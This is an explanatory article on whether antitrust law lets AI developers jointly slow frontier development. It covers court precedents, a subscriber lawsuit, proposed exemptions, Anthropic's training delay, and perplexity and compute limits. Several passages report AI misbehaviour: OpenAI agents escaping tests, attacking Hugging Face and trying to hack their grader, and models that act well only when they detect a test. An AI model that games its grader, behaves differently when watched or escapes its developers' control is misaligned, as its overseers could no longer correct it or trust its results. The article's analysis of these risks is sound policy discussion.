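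In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, concludes that courts would probably uphold most joint safety work but might condemn a joint pause as a limit on output. Courts sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when competitors in an industry have to cooperate for the product to exist. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. A joint pause in AI would be unfamiliar, but companies can build AI without one.

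Even a company that expects to win has reason to avoid a lawsuit. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and successful private plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal delay had cost 10 million subscribers $2 each a month for six months, they would have lost $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

### Why public safety is not a defence

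The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price. An engineer could not discuss fees until a client had chosen whom to hire. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger people who used the buildings and bridges.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress, by passing the Sherman Act, had already decided that competition generally produces better and safer goods and services. A judge applying the rule of reason can ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good. An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

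Under the ruling, AI companies could still argue that a shared safety test expands the market because customers will buy more AI if they trust it. But they could not defend a joint pause by arguing that racing is dangerous, which is the main reason anyone wants one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. That harm is a good reason for Congress to act, but it fits poorly with a test that counts only effects on competition.

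### What carmakers did in the name of clean air

Two cases involving car exhaust help explain why the law distrusts competitors who cooperate for the public good.

In the 1950s, as smog worsened in Los Angeles, American carmakers began a joint programme to develop pollution controls and agreed to share their patents without charge. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had used the programme to delay cleaner cars, by agreeing that none would install new pollution controls before the others or advertise its cars as cleaner.

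The carmakers had told California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models, and the carmakers met that deadline with their own equipment. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial.

Sharing patents spread good ideas, but it also removed much of the reward for reducing pollution, because a carmaker that invented a better device would gain no customers from it. In Gan's model of the AI race, publishing all capability research has a similar effect, but it makes everyone safer because the reward it removes is for speed.

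The European case involved BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group. Their diesel cars could clean their exhaust by spraying a urea solution, AdBlue, into it. Using more AdBlue reduced pollution but required a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies discussed the technology at regular meetings and agreed on tank sizes. They also assured each other that none would clean its cars' exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so.

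In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' cooperation, telling them that they could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss the fluid's quality and jointly develop software to control the dose.

AI companies that agreed to pause would hold back a dangerous product, whereas the carmakers were accused of holding back a remedy. But an agreement on AI safeguards could also hold back remedies. If developers agreed on a minimum set of precautions and promised each other not to do more, they would end the competition on safety that Amodei's "race to the top" relies on.

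### Three agreements AI companies might make

#### Sharing findings about dangerous behaviour

Suppose a company discovers that its model behaves well only when it detects a test, and tells its rivals about the problem and how to check for it. This is probably legal, since it limits nobody's sales and may improve everyone's products. The legal risk is that the companies might also reveal release dates, prices or customer plans, which would help them avoid competing with each other. A rival that tests an unreleased model could work out some of this information for itself.

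In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. CEI, a free-market think tank, told federal regulators that some antitrust experts see a legal risk even in Project Glasswing, a defensive effort in which Anthropic gave companies including Google and Microsoft early access to a model so they could find security flaws.

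#### Adopting a common test before release

A shared safety test is also likely to be legal if any developer can use it and each decides for itself what to do about a bad result. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told regulators that joint work on standards and safety testing often helps competition. The legal risk is higher if companies promise each other not to release a model that fails, or design the test so that a smaller competitor cannot pass.

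Companies have misused safety standards in this way before. In 1980 an American fire-safety association voted on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against their new competitor, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to what the steel-pipe makers had done. An AI test written mainly by the largest developers would deserve similar suspicion if it required, for example, an expensive procedure that did little to measure danger.

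#### Agreeing to delay training

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they knew how to make them safe. Felstead found in 2025 that the legal risk depends on what makes the companies pause.

| What makes companies pause | Legal risk under American law |
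|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Substantial, though the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| They sign a contract with each other | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A law requires it | None under antitrust law |

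The auditor's contracts are still risky because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement between the companies. Companies in an assurance game need to be confident that their rivals will hold back too, and antitrust law penalises some of the most reliable ways to give them that confidence.

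Conditional promises are legally awkward for the same reason. If Anthropic announces that it will pause when its rivals do, it has not made an agreement, but a court might find one if a rival publicly accepts. Even an invitation can cause legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled the case in 2010, and the FTC did not have to prove that the competitor had accepted.

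### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

The complaint focuses on September 12, when Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly responded in agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

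The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to private agreements between companies. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through deals with each other. The subscribers also say they fear a catastrophe, but they trust competition and public rules more than cooperation between the companies.

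To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely share an opinion. That looks difficult on the public evidence. Four executives endorsing the same idea is much less than a commitment to delay particular models, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors alone cannot support such a claim. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. But if the case survives long enough for their lawyers to obtain the companies' private messages, the lawyers could learn more from those than from the public statements.

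No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which it announced after the lawsuit began, is legally safer because Anthropic acted alone. If OpenAI now delayed its training by six weeks, the subscribers would probably cite that as evidence of an agreement, even if OpenAI had decided independently.

### Ways to make cooperation safer

#### Guidance and advance review

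For 24 years, American companies could consult official guidelines on working with competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" where regulators would normally not challenge a collaboration, such as when the companies together had no more than 20 percent of the market, or when at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The agencies were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

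Restoring the old safety zones would do little for the leading AI developers, which are too large and too few to qualify. The ICLE, a research centre that favours light regulation, wants a higher limit of 25 percent for joint research, but that would probably exclude these developers too. New guidelines could help more if regulators used them to address safety work directly and explain when they would judge a pause case by case.

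Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. A favourable answer gives only limited reassurance, because the department can change its mind later and customers and states can still sue. A six-month review would also come too late for a pause meant to begin next week, although regulators promised answers within seven days for some health projects during the Covid pandemic.

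#### Joint research and standards

Congress has partly protected joint research since 1984, and the current law also covers joint production and organisations that write standards. Courts must judge the work this law covers by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. In the earlier example, they would owe $120 million instead of $360 million.

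This law would suit a joint project to develop safety tests. However, it doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members sell, so it probably would not cover a joint pause. It also protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead proposes that Congress extend the law to time-limited pauses that respond to a specific danger and undergo review.

#### An exemption from Congress

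In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that goes further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI dangers, including theft, help with making weapons, and models that escape human control. It would also let them agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department in writing which danger concerned them and what they planned to restrict.

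The bill has several protections against abuse. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce one of the listed dangers, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of its action serving another purpose. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information it received. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase AI dangers overall, perhaps because a less careful foreign developer would take the lead.

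The requirement to prove an exclusive purpose could still deter honest companies. A developer that is falling behind benefits commercially from a pause, even if it also fears a catastrophe, and its customers could use that benefit against it in court. The bill also has weaknesses from the customers' point of view, because companies would not need approval before starting a delay, the delay would have no fixed time limit, and their notice to the government would stay secret.

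In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill because they think cautious company lawyers are discouraging legitimate work on AI security. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports that senators also tried to attach a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

#### A government rule

A rule that required every developer to pause at a certain danger level would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other. They could campaign for the rule together, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from jointly lobbying for legislation.

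Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The White House accord therefore would not protect signatories that used their regular meetings to agree on release dates, even if officials attended.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

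In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety discussions between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin the work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

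Altman's position is sound for sharing safety findings and developing tests. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Amodei has a stronger case if companies want to discuss how fast to develop. A waiver from regulators would not fully solve his problem, because regulators can promise not to sue but only Congress can stop customers from suing. Permission to discuss slowing down also would not allow companies to agree to do it.

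The Trump administration was unsympathetic to companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them limit development by agreement. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

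These suspicions are reasonable, because a joint slowdown could protect the leaders' profits and a broad exemption would make it hard to challenge. But a company can consistently ask for both regulation and an exemption. If it wanted every developer to slow down, it would prefer a law, and might seek permission for a private agreement in case Congress did nothing. The details of the request are better evidence of its purpose. A company mainly interested in safety should be willing to accept a short time limit, outside supervision and a ban on discussing prices.

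In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted prompt answers from regulators about specific plans, but warned against a general exemption because industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another thought direct regulation of AI would be the best policy.

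The experts disagreed about how much current law allows. Some thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason. One objected that this approach would encourage regulators to weigh competition against safety, which they are not qualified to do and which the 1978 engineers' ruling may forbid. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because regulators can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not publish a count of the answers, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a survey of expert opinion.

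### Would Europe allow it?

The main European rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly prohibits agreements that limit production or "technical development". It applies to American companies if their agreement affects competition in Europe, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue.

European law is more flexible than American law in that companies can defend even a serious restriction by showing that it meets four conditions. It must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave some competition in place. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies can also count some benefits to society if the customers harmed by the restriction belong to the group that benefits. Preventing a catastrophe could meet that test, since the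 companies' subscribers would be among the people protected.

The companies would still have to prove that their pause reduced the danger and that nothing less restrictive would have worked, which would be hard to do for an event that has never happened. In a 2023 case about a proposed football league, the European Union's highest court held that an agreement whose object is to restrict competition must satisfy the four conditions even if it has a legitimate public aim.

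Europe has a separate exemption for joint research, but it does not cover agreements to limit output, and competitors lose its automatic protection if their combined market share exceeds 25 percent. Companies with a new kind of question can ask the European Commission for an informal guidance letter. They would need to ask even if Congress passed the Schiff-Banks bill, because an American exemption would not stop the Commission from fining them over a pause that affected European customers.

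## Can AI companies agree on how fast to develop?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and within hours the heads of three competing developers agreed. By early December, Anthropic had postponed one training run and OpenAI had proposed a measurement that companies could use to set shared limits, but no two companies had publicly agreed on a limit. Antitrust law was one obstacle. The industry also had not settled what to measure, and each possible limit leaves companies some way to keep racing.

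### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

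Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent, so researchers had little to study. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

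Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
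- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, and by the end of November Amodei reported that the company had begun working with them. Although evaluators do not slow a company down, they could make a later slowdown believable to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies often lack that credibility.

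### What the other chief executives agreed to

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei on the day his essay came out. They endorsed the general case for slowing down, but their statements did not commit OpenAI, SpaceXAI or Google to admitting evaluators or delaying a model. A company that intended to keep racing could have made the same statements.

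Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in their growth. But the executives who agreed also had financial interests, as critics quickly pointed out.

### Three objections from home

David Sacks objected that companies that want to slow down can simply do it themselves. He was right, and Anthropic later delayed its next model on its own. His objection is also awkward for Amodei's position, because a company that believes the danger is grave might be expected to accept some commercial loss to reduce it. But in Gan's model, near-total restraint by one of three companies delivers only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

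Dave Karpf, who often analyzes essays by technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that the industry should not police itself and that Amodei in particular should have less power. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. It had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

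Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf, because most of it concerns legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, to limit how quickly companies can use new models to improve later ones, and to regulate the pace of frontier AI development generally. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic sets its own limits, and Karpf's objection still applies fully to those.

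Trent suspects that pacing would protect the leading companies, and writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Whether he is right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company has a million chips and a challenger has 100,000. If each may use only 15 percent of its chips to improve its models, the leader still has ten times as many for that purpose, so the challenger has no better chance of catching up. If the limit is instead a ceiling on how capable a model can be, the leader has to stop there, while the challenger can keep improving until it catches up. Requiring expensive audits would hurt the challenger most of all, because an audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

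### What Anthropic did in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that it could not yet provide the alignment and security the next generation needed, and it wanted time to make the model's behaviour more reliable and protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

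Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research, and older models for any purpose. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He proposes that the law initially set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

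Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading in a volatile share is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors will punish any sign of restraint. Investors may have concluded that this much restraint would cost the company very little.

### How much time did it buy?

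The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them when the run begins.

The estimate comes from the group's takeoff model, a computer simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The forecasters compare when certain capabilities arrive with and without a delay, and report the median across a wide range of possible outcomes. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

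If Anthropic keeps up the waiting period, it could matter more, because it applies again to each new model. The table gives Lifland's estimates for two milestones. The last column gives Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence, from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
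|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model they already had, which would be only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

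These estimates depend on how quickly AI is already speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Partly on that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that applied it only to major new models would lose less time.

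Olle Häggström, a longstanding critic of the race, compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, and the delay in the simulation is less than half of that because research continues during each wait.

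However, counting days leaves out some of the benefit. If Anthropic improves its security before it trains a more powerful model, that model will be harder to steal, even if it arrives only three days later than it would have. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for a longer one. But these benefits depend on what Anthropic does with the time, and it has not yet had a chance to show results.

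### Would Chinese developers catch up?

The most common argument against an American slowdown is that Chinese developers would not join it. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he says American companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

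On those figures, the United States could slow down briefly and still keep a lead. Even if Anthropic's delay set the country back by the full six weeks, that would use up only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A 60-day waiting period, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by about four months, would use up between a third and two-thirds. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or fell further behind for other reasons.

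American AI companies that slow down might fall behind Chinese competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which could slow Chinese companies too. Those companies have also learned from American models by training on their answers, so they could slow somewhat if American companies released fewer new models. But if American companies keep discovering better methods without using them, a spy or a departing employee could take those methods to a Chinese company that would.

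Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates how much time safety will need. He thinks making the risk very small would probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to try to negotiate an international agreement. Under his plan, if China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

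Amodei's third step also involves China, and he welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he says little about international agreements in his second essay, and suggests that the right choices could make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, American companies could achieve part of that by agreeing among themselves, but in Lifland's view they could only buy time for governments to negotiate.

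### Choosing a number to limit

Companies that agreed to slow down would still need a way to tell whether they had slowed down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity.

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

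Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis for the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

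Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is a single number that developers already track during training, so a company could stop before it had a finished model. It also reflects general ability better than an exam in one subject. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though competitors could tell from them how far the company had got. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures despite this disadvantage and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

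On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit the gap between its capabilities and people's. It proposes "evolving limits" on this gap and says developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

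The proposal did not specify the first limit. In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since companies have to choose a measure before they can choose a number. But a limit that moves whenever developers judge their safeguards adequate may never stop them.

#### What perplexity misses

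Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, that it does not show what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low it can go. It also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think the most serious problem with the proposal is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to reach fully automated AI research through later training alone. They suggest that an independent organisation could make companies' models comparable by testing them all on the same texts.

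Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to identify, and some apparent tricks might be legitimate. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and either change could make its scores hard to compare with other companies' scores.

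A perplexity limit could also lead to a sudden jump later, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to raise it, developers could use all those methods at once. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. They still support a limit if a reasonable outsider judges compliance, because it would gain time now and companies could improve the rule later.

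If Larsen and colleagues are right that later training could be enough, a perplexity limit might change how companies make AI more capable without slowing them much. One form of later training, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for completing tasks. This may bring its own dangers, because the model can learn to cheat to earn rewards. OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader during the Hugging Face incident.

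#### Limiting computing power instead

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose instead limiting how much computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. Each company would regularly report how it used its chips, and an independent auditor would check the report. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent, and other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

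They expect very rapid progress, an "intelligence explosion", once AI automates AI research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay it by about a year, far longer than any of the waiting periods would. They expect this delay alone to be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

Capping the computing power used to develop new models also has commercial advantages. A company could use the freed chips to serve customers, and selling more of its existing models would recover some of the income it loses by delaying new ones. Because companies would still need the chips, this kind of slowdown would threaten Nvidia less than one that left them idle.

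Deciding what counts as capability research is difficult. A study of how models reason could improve safety and also help a company build a stronger model, and the company would have an incentive to label it safety work. Better methods would also let researchers achieve more with the same chips, so a fixed cap would gradually become less strict.

The main options would require different evidence and leave different loopholes.

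| Limit on | What an auditor would examine | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capability research | Records of how the company uses its chips | Find methods that get more from each chip |
| Perplexity | Training data, code and test scores | Make models more capable after pretraining |
| Use of new models in AI research | Logs of who used a model and for what | Continue research with the previous model |
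| Public release | Which models customers can use | Build and use stronger models internally |

Combining limits would close some of these gaps. For example, a company subject to both a perplexity limit and a cap on computing power would have fewer chips for reinforcement learning. But each additional rule requires more inspection and adds another definition for the companies to dispute.

### Models that the public cannot use

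Release is the easiest of these to check, since any customer can see whether a model is on sale, but it is the least useful for slowing development. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals who might use it to plan attacks, but the company's own researchers can still use it.

A company that doesn't release a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help design a successor, which is how recursive self-improvement happens. The company might even speed up, because it can use chips for research that would have served customers.

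An unreleased model can also cause harm directly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of the company's own tests, so a ban on releases would not have prevented the attack. Amodei's proposed law would cover such cases because it would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. Lifland supports that power because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work accurately, although he expects its use to be contested.

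Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress also undermines trust between rivals. An agreement on speed would therefore have to cover models from the start of training.

### Would a rival have reason to trust this restraint?

Rivals deciding whether to slow down in return would want to know which companies are covered, what they would measure, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that cheated.

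Anthropic's delay and waiting period cover only Anthropic. OpenAI's proposal would cover every leading developer, but by early December none of them, including OpenAI, had publicly accepted a limit under it. The White House accord covers more companies but does not address how fast they develop AI.

The start date of a training run is easy to define, but it is a poor measure of how quickly a company is progressing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, in which case it could spend the six weeks on their later training as part of its normal cycle. The 14-day wait requires more judgement, since Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. It could honestly classify a project as safety work when a rival would call the same project capability research.

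Embedded evaluators could settle much of this. They could see whether a training run had started, how the company was using its chips in the meantime, and whether researchers were using a new model during its waiting period. A public statement from them would give a rival better evidence than anything in Amodei's essays. Another reader expected that an employee would expose a fake delay. That is plausible at a company whose staff have protested publicly before, but rivals could not count on it. OpenAI's proposal is less developed here because Pachocki did not name anyone to judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

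Neither company would face a set penalty for breaking its word. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors might sue if it lied to them about the delay, but that would punish the lie, not the racing. If Anthropic announced next week that it had started pretraining early, it would lose some of its reputation but owe nobody anything. In a repeated game, its rivals could respond by ending their own restraint, but none of them has promised any.
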